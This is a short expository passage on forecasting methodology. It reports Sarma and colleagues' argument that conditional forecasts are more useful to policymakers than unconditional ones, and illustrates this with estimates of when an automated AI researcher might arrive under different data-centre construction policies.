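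A forecast of any of these events still doesn't show what a decision-maker should do. Sarma and colleagues point out that someone who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance. They recommend conditional questions about what would happen under different policies. For example, a forecaster might give an automated AI researcher a 40% chance of arriving by 2029 if companies build data centres as planned, and a 25% chance if the government limits construction. The forecaster therefore estimates that the limit would reduce the chance by 15 percentage points. A minister deciding whether to impose the limit needs that estimate more than the median date.
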